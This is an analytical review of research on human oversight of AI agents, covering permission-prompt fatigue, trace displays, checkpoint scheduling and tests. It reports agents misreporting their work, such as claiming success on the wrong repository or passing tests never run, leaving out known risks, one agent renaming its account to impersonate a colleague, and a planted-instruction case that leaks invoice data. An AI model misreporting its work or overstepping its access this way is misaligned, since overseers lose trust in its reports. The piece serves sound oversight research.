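In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts during coding tasks. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

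The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed six that the testers blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer did equally well throughout.

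These are the most relevant numbers available on approval fatigue, and they are bad enough to indicate a problem even if the study has some fairly serious flaws. But Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the comparison favours the product in several ways. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command couldn't do much damage in an environment built for a study. They had less reason to read the prompt than a developer with access to a live database.

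Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we don't know how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at the same rate, their 13.6% reflected some ability to tell the two apart, but their 5% late in the session reflected hardly any.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people. Anthropic does not say that it chose the command's position at random. If the command was instead swapped in after a set amount of time, testers who clicked through prompts without reading them would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and the late group would have contained more of them. The block rate would then fall with the number of prompts even if nobody's attention had changed. If the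 positions were random, the same decline would be good evidence of fatigue.

Even if the whole decline is real, fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result. Had the testers stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. Even before they had time to get tired, they approved roughly five out of six. Perhaps they arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", didn't recognise the danger, or didn't think that checking commands was part of the job. Shorter sessions would do little about any of these.

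People have done much better in studies where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per decision.

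In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the safe ones, in a median time of 16.3 seconds. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier, so even a fully attentive reviewer could have missed them.

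These people had different tasks from Anthropic's testers, and Yan's participants read descriptions in plain English instead of shell commands, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how often bad requests appeared. Another of Yan's groups also suggests that frequency isn't the only factor. For these 44 participants, software had already allowed eight of the harmless actions, so seven of their ten prompts were for actions that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those actions, no better than the group that saw seven in 18 prompts. Rarity may start to matter only when bad requests are much less common than seven in 18.

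Still, Yan's participants show that people can refuse many bad requests in eight seconds when the description is clear and they are paying attention. Lack of time is therefore probably not the main reason Anthropic's testers caught so few.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users who refuse 3% would be refusing thirty times as many prompts as that reviewer, presumably because they often object for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to use a different tool.

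Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier post. The rise since then might mean that users became less careful, or that newer models made fewer objectionable requests.

Users reject 39% of plans, but not necessarily because they read plans more carefully. A developer may reject a workable plan because they prefer another design or the plan reminded them of a requirement they forgot to mention. Someone who refuses a command usually objects to one step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, makes a similar distinction and recommends that tools let users say whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or time pressure.

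The 39% shows that these users still sometimes say no to their agents. But we can't tell from it whether they catch a larger share of the faults in plans than in commands, because nobody knows how many of the rejected plans, or of the accepted ones, were faulty.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find prompts tiresome. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% of users had either turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Approval rates leave out what happens in those sessions because users see no prompts to approve or refuse.

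Public accident reports are consistent with this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. They judged that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Some reports belong to both groups. People don't usually report accidents that they prevented, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often prompts work. But they suggest that prompts often fail because people have switched them off, which a minimum reading time would not prevent and might encourage.

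### Careful with code, careless with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found little support for the idea that inattentive approval is a habit of careless developers, which an organisation could avoid by choosing its reviewers well. They asked how often the developers approved each of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, using the internet or reading files that contain secrets, without close review.

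Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can spend an hour reviewing an agent's code and still barely glance at the commands the agent ran while writing it. Reading the code won't necessarily reveal what those commands did.

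"At least one type of action" is an easy threshold to meet. The 61% would include a developer who lets an agent look things up online without much scrutiny but reads every deletion command. The figures for individual types of action are lower, from 36% of developers for using the internet and outside services to 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. The 21% is still alarming, because a leaked password is hard to take back.

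Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) less often let through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possibility is that people who read diffs are more careful in general.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they see. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely when the agents asked for approval.

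The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent developers as a whole. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly. If developers are reluctant to admit carelessness, the true figures are higher.

### What more time can do for a reviewer who isn't looking

The earlier formula for the catch rate assumed that the reviewer was examining the work. We can drop that assumption by multiplying it by *a*, the share of requests that the reviewer actually examines:

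catch rate = *a* × *c*(1 − e^(−*kt*))

As before, *c* is the share of faults that the material could reveal and *k* is the speed at which the reviewer finds them. As an invented example, suppose the prompts contain enough information to reveal every danger, so *c* is 1, and an attentive reviewer spots half the dangers within five seconds.

| Share of requests examined | Catch rate with 10 seconds | Catch rate with 20 seconds |
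|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 19% |
| 40% | 30% | 38% |
| 100% | 75% | 94% |

A reviewer who looks at one request in five, for ten seconds each, catches 15% of the dangerous ones, which is close to what Anthropic's testers managed. Doubling the time spent on each request adds only four percentage points, while looking at twice as many requests adds 15.

A forced wait might prompt some people to read the request, or annoy them into turning the prompts off. Experiments in which people search for rare targets have had mixed results on whether delays help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that neither slowing people down nor adding a second searcher helped. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which is similar to the seeded errors that some teams use,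 but it also caused more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the bias towards answering "nothing there". A delay can plausibly stop someone from pressing a key too early out of habit, but it helps less when they aren't paying attention.

That second problem may be the larger one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The participants got no feedback, so people can miss rare targets more often even without it.

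When people's minds wandered, they were less accurate and took longer to decide that a display contained no T. The evidence relies on people's own reports, and searching for letters is much duller than most software work. But it is a reason to be careful with logs of review time, because some of the slowest approvals may come from people whose minds were wandering.

Attention partly recovered overnight in Vance and colleagues' experiment. In the programming study, a visible failure seemed to make people more suspicious, though perhaps only until the next task went well. A reviewer may therefore scrutinize twenty prompts spread over a morning more closely than the last twenty of a hundred, even if they spend the same number of seconds on each.

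## Whether summaries and better displays can replace reading time

Much of what an agent does has no bearing on whether its answer is right. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. An average run had about 12 steps, and a person needed only about three of them to check the answer. The rest were mostly loading homepages, scrolling and abandoned searches. If software could pick out the three useful steps, a reviewer might catch just as many errors in much less time.

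Researchers have built several such displays and tested them on people. The displays usually saved time, but they rarely helped people catch clearly more errors, and they sometimes made people more confident in wrong answers.

### Three studies of one web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, in which an agent browses the web and the user can read a trace, a record of the agent's steps in text and screenshots.

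In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a trace that listed three items added to a food order, but the order contained only two. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

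The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a short written explanation with links to screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, plus a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests. With each display, participants judged three answers, two of which were wrong.

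| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written explanation with links | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist had the best results but also took the longest, and each display came with different tasks, so the table doesn't prove that the checklist itself helped. Participants' explanations for their mistakes are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but an agent can visit the right website, apply the right filters and still copy the wrong price.

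In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the checklist to the full trace, so clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual results typically vary), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new display. The 41-second difference is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of roughly 62 seconds. After the correction, g is −0.65, negative because the time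 fell. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so even this effect is uncertain.

With the new display, overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). Judging by the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of answer, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new display. The whole gain came from two fewer rejections of correct answers. But participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 (g = 0.85).

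People caught the same share of errors in less time with the display, which is in a sense what designers of such displays hope for. But across all the answers they saved 12 seconds out of 233, or 5%, and people who missed an error were more certain that there wasn't one. They may be less likely to take a second look or ask a colleague.

One possible cause is that the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display put a green tick next to it. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

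Zhang and colleagues got similar results with another design. Their software reopens the web pages that the agent relied on, with its searches and filters still in place, and highlights the relevant parts. Among 14 participants, the average time for tasks they got right fell from 168 seconds to 130, and confidence across all tasks rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the software and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

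A 22% saving in review time is useful but small compared with the growth in agents' work. If review time rose in proportion to job length, and job length kept doubling every 3.6 months, that growth would cancel the saving in about six weeks.

### Showing where an action came from

The biggest improvement came from giving people information that ordinary permission prompts leave out. Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note with planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

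The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename looks ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to remember the original restriction and know what went into the file.

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person made 12 decisions. The first group saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The second also saw the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also got the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth got the same facts as the third, but with the instruction at the top and the relevant events combined into one statement just above the buttons. In the invoice case, this group read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. They still had to decide whether that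 broke the user's rule.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Between the first row and the third, unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points while the median time more than doubled. The log therefore didn't replace reading time. With it, reviewers could find more problems, but they took longer because they had more to read. Refusals of safe requests rose by only about four points, so the drop in unsafe approvals didn't come just from people refusing more of everything.

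Comparing the last two rows is a cleaner test of presentation, because both groups had the same facts. People who saw the organised version approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 39 in the other group, and decided about five seconds faster. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the reorganisation may have made no difference to unsafe approvals.

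It also showed no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved seven of 30. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

Participants also found both fuller displays more tiring, rating their workload at 43 or 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description. A developer who answered 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them at 33 seconds each, up from 27 minutes at 16 seconds each. Fuller displays are therefore practical only if the agent asks less often.

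### When the agent writes the summary

Participants in this study saw only correct statements. In the proposed system, software would produce these statements by recording the agent's tool calls and tracking which files came from which, without reading the agent's description of its work. When Hossain and colleagues tested this software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations, so even an independent summary can miss some.

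Most summaries that reviewers read come from the agent itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Such low coverage isn't a fault in itself, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

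Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the contents of each agent's plan, log and report into six types of action and compared the sequences. When an agent had followed its plan, its report resembled the log. More worryingly, the further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. This measure is crude because a typical report contained only four claims, but it suggests a problem with relying on the plan during review. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers often treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan could find that they match even though the agent did something else.

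Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. Some of these claims matter little, as when one agent correctly created four to-do files but reported 14 outstanding items when there were ten.

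Other summaries would mislead a reviewer about whether the job was finished. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but it had used the wrong repository, so the pull request it was working on hadn't changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. The tests and the health check had actually run, so a reviewer looking for supporting evidence would have found some.

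Claims of success deserve the most suspicion. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had then conceded a mistake, and found that 69% of the claims overstated what the agent had achieved. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers can usually believe an agent that admits failure and should spend their time checking agents that report success.

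Asking the agent to check again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked the agent to check, item by item, whether a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column was missing.

### What agents' reports leave out

A report can also mislead by omission. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on 37 software problems and wrote 4,799 questions about the work, including failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. They then had an AI model answer the questions from different records of the work.

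| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

In one case, the agent had noticed that its change could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then visited from another device, but nobody could have learned this from its reports. Even for 30 problems that the agents had fixed by the end, according to tests they couldn't see, the gap between the reports and the full record was 35 percentage points.

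Many of the questions concerned details that a reviewer might not need, but Xu and colleagues found about as large a gap on the questions that two AI models picked out as relevant to supervision. The reader was a model with no deadline, so a busy person would probably learn less from the same reports.

Reading the terminal text recovered some of the information missing from the reports, but it was about four times as long. When Xu and colleagues instead had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same length, the share of correct answers rose by only about eight percentage points. Including the evidence about an omitted event helped, but briefly mentioning the event did not.

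The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. A reviewer can therefore get much of the missing information by asking, but has to know what to ask, and someone who doesn't know about the password problem is unlikely to ask about it.

### Linking claims to records

Some developers try to solve this by attaching evidence to each claim. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes news stories from data and links each statement to the line of code or the web page behind it. Its designers say the links make statements traceable, not that they make them correct. A link lets the reader find the calculation quickly, but the calculation may still be wrong. *TRACER* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that people may trust such links too much.

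Links work best for claims about actions, because the log either contains the action or it doesn't. Claims about outcomes are harder to check this way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files but never running them. A reader needs a link from that claim to a test run, and a display could warn that there isn't one.

Software can do some of this comparison. Yang and colleagues gave an AI model a list of common reporting faults and had it check each claim against the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked whether the report contained any. This check could save a reviewer a lot of searching, but a report that accurately describes bad work would still pass.

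A display can also make missing evidence obvious. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that was asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum and answered from what it called "domain knowledge", without finding the answer on any page. The final answer might look the same as a well-researched one, but a reviewer would see immediately that the display had no evidence pages for it.

### Passing tests as a summary

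A test result is also a summary, since it reduces thousands of lines of code to a pass or a fail. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often relied on test results instead of reading the code, and some treated a pass as a guarantee. One proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and then treat the code as a "complete black box". This is more defensible than trusting whatever tests the agent wrote, because a person still has to work out what the software should do. It depends entirely on how good the tests are, as several developers acknowledged.

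An agent's own tests seem to be a poor guide to whether its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. When an agent stopped with its own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. Among attempts at the same stage, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's final test passed and 47.9% when it failed, so the agent's test result was almost no help in predicting the hidden test result. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

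Independent tests have gaps too. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) created 500 changes that broke a program's documented behaviour but passed all its existing tests. In one, a program meant to count only exact matches as correct began accepting answers with a similar meaning, which would change the meaning of every score it produced. Sun and colleagues chose the changes because they passed the tests, so the study doesn't show how common such faults are. But a reviewer who saw only the test results would have had no reason to reject any of the 500.

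Sometimes a test doesn't check what its name suggests. Sun and colleagues describe a project whose tests of its connection to an outside service passed because the program reused an old, saved response. It had never contacted the service. To notice this, a reviewer needs to see what the test did as well as whether it passed.

### What a reviewer has to be able to check

A reviewer who approves work from a summary should be able to see the original request in the user's own words, the exact action or change awaiting approval, and where its contents came from. That would have been enough in the invoice example. For finished work, the reviewer also needs to know which checks ran, on which version and under what conditions, which would have shown that the "healthy" deployment was the old version. These facts should come from recorded events, not from the agent's account.

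The summary should also list what the agent assumed, couldn't find or didn't finish. A note that the agent had estimated the youth price would have alerted anyone reading the aquarium answer. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study particularly liked the list of assumptions for this reason.

Even an honest and complete summary will miss some faults. One participant in the third study said it was possible to check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. If a cheaper ticket was on a page the agent never opened, there is no record of it to display. A summary also can't include the result of a test nobody thought to write. In the room-booking task from the programming study, an accurate summary could have listed a dozen passing tests without including the one that mattered, for two classes booked back to back.

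In other cases, the right answer depends on what the user wants. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. A display can show that the agent had to choose, but the reviewer still needs time to decide which choice is right.

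## Where to place the checks: staged checkpoints and spot checks

Better displays save some reading time, but far too little to keep up with the growth in agents' work. Most of that work will go unread, so reviewers have to choose what to look at and when. Checkpoints partway through a job limit how far a mistake spreads, and spot checks of finished jobs show how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Finding the cheapest times to check

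Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checkpoints as a scheduling problem. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same cycle. They checked whether the latest result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps in order until they found the first mistake. They then corrected the agent, and it redid the work from that step onwards.

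Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, when a mistake in the second step could mean redoing everything. But checking every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, and one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

To find a compromise, Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time for each possible schedule. Suppose the user has verified the first *i* steps and will next check after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the job is

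T[*i*, *j*] = C + P(steps *i*+1 to *j* all succeed) × V(*j*) + Σ P(step *m* is the first to fail) × (D + F + R + V(*m*−1))

C is the time to confirm the result, and D is the time to diagnose the error by inspecting steps *i*+1 to *m*. F is the time to tell the agent how to fix step *m*, and R is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*. The sum covers every step from *i*+1 to *j* that could be the first to fail. V is the expected remaining time if the user chooses the best checkpoints from that point on. After a correction, the expected remaining time is V(*m*−1), because the steps before *m* are fine but the redone steps may fail again.

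Their example is a five-step task in which the agent's chances of getting each step right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. It gets all five right only 32% of the time. Suppose confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute. We can leave out F, because every error needs correcting no matter when the user finds it.

The solution starts from the last step and works backwards. If the user has verified four steps, the only remaining check is at the end. It takes one minute, and there is a 15% chance of spending two more minutes on diagnosis and redoing and then being in the same position again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.5 minutes. If the user has verified three steps, they can check after step 4, for an expected 3.1 minutes, or wait until the end, for 2.4. Waiting is better. Repeating this for each earlier position gives the full schedule:

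| Steps already verified | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 minutes |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 minutes |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 minutes |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.5 minutes |

The user should therefore check after step 2 and again at the end. This takes 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. (The solution printed in the paper also has a check after step 3, which by this formula adds about half a minute.) The early check is worthwhile because there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first two steps fails, and three more steps would then build on the mistake.

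The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the user should check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only once, at the end, if it gets 99% right. Even at 99%, about 15% of runs would contain an error, which the user would have to catch in that single check.

### What happened when people used the schedule

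Zhou and colleagues then tested the method on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's recommended checks and once with only a final check.

The average time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. With these checks, people finished about 29% sooner when the error came early and 2% sooner when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

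The agent made a mistake in every run in this comparison. Participants also supervised one error-free run, but with only one of the two schedules. When nothing goes wrong, an extra check can only add time, so users of a reliable agent would save less than 13.54% and might lose time overall.

About 78% of the time in the experiment was spent waiting for the agent rather than reviewing its work. The intermediate checks helped largely by cutting the time spent redoing work by 22%. If the agent ran ten times faster, the checks would save much less waiting, so the model's recommended number of checks would fall, even though the agent would be no more reliable and its mistakes would be just as harmful.

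If every step in a task is equally reliable, the exact positions of the checks may not matter much. Zhou and colleagues simulated the same tasks under that assumption and compared their schedule with checks at random steps. With the right number of checks, the random schedules took only slightly longer on average. In another simulation, where steps 6 to 9 of 16 failed more often than the rest, their model's schedule had more of its checks at those steps.

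### When the reviewer can miss the error

The model minimises time on the assumption that a person who checks faulty work always notices the fault. But Zhou and colleagues observed that people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants. In three of these, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where it had gone wrong, because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

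Suppose each check in the five-step example catches only half of the errors. Assume also that the reviewer never objects to correct work, and that the agent is as likely to fail when redoing a step as it was the first time.

| Checks | Runs that end with an unnoticed error |
|---|---|
| At the end only | 46% |
| After step 2 and at the end, with the final check covering only steps 3 to 5 | 46% |
| After step 2 and at the end, with the final check covering everything | 35% |

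All three figures would be zero with a perfect reviewer. The extra check in the second row doesn't improve quality, because the reviewer still examines each step only once, but it saves time by finding some errors sooner. In the third row, the reviewer examines the first two steps twice and so has a second chance to catch errors in them.

If each review has a 50% chance of catching an error that stays in the work, three independent reviews will catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If the second and third reviewers assume that the first one checked the work properly, the figure stays near 50%. The model includes this kind of trust, because it treats everything before a verified step as correct. This trust also cut the time participants spent on each check by 38% with the intermediate schedule, because they had to think about only the most recent steps.

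A team that wants both benefits could keep the early checks brief and have the final reviewer start again from the original request. The checks also need to differ from one another. In the programming study, someone who didn't think of testing two back-to-back bookings would probably have missed that defect three times in a row. A colleague who thought of a different test would add more than another check by the same person.

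### How early errors enter and how late they show

Zhou and colleagues' method needs an estimate of how likely each step is to fail, which few teams have. A simpler argument for early checks is that the errors behind failed runs often occur early and become visible much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its source. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

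In one case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the next 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked the chat early on could have seen the problem, while a reviewer at the end would have found only that the agent hadn't done the job.

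In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This is encouraging for human checkpoints, because a person who looked in the right place could have found that evidence.

These figures come only from runs that failed, so they leave out errors that the agents noticed and repaired. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of about 33 steps in one group and nine in another. If the pattern holds for longer jobs, half of the errors in a four-hour run would occur after about the first 43 minutes (18% of the run), so a single early check can't replace a later one.

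Stopping the agent is only part of the remedy. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again, so the reviewer would also have to change the instructions. Restoring the agent does not undo its effects elsewhere, such as the renamed account.

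Some systems schedule checks by events instead of by step number. In Sun and colleagues' system, the agent must ask about an unresolved choice with serious consequences before it does any work that depends on the answer. It must also review its own work before reporting if a tool failed, or if it has made 10 tool calls or worked for five minutes. This directs the person's attention to problems the agent has noticed. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, so a team still needs some checks that happen whether or not the agent asks.

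### Approving the plan

The earliest possible checkpoint is the plan, but experiments so far suggest that reviewers often miss faulty plans. If they caught them reliably, stopping errors at this stage, before they spread, would take the least effort.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as changing money and booking a flight. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. Half of the participants could edit the plans, and half could approve or change each action as the agent worked. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

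Among the people who could not edit the plans, about 13% on average distrusted the flawed plans, and about the same share distrusted the sound ones. If they had rejected every plan they distrusted, the catch rate would have equalled the false rejection rate, and an approved plan would have been no more likely to be sound than an unreviewed one. The flawed plans were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice."

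Letting people edit the plans helped a little in one case and did harm in others. The plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. None of the participants who had to accept this plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But participants also edited plans that had nothing wrong with them. Setting an alarm succeeded 89% to 95% of the time without plan editing, depending on the group, but only 75% to 82% of the time with it.

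The quality of a plan was also a poor guide to the outcome. In one task, the agent followed a flawed plan to pay off a credit card and still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. In another, it had a sound plan for a trip to Japan but usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded only 6% of the time. When people could supervise the actions, success on that task rose to 22% or 23%. Across the experiment, 235 of 717 attempts with a top-quality plan ended in a wrong result.

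The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was weak even when the paper came out, so current agents would follow their plans much better. The finding about people is less likely to be out of date, because newer models write more polished plans, which may make the remaining flaws harder to see. Participants also had little at stake and no knowledge of a real project to draw on.

Professional developers have that knowledge, but they don't always use it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, and six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could easily undo it. One of the five later lost 30 minutes during deployment because of a section they had skipped. Skimming a plan makes sense if a careful review of the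 code follows, but it is risky if the code reviewer relies on the plan. One interviewee did this, barely looking at finished code after seeing the plan.

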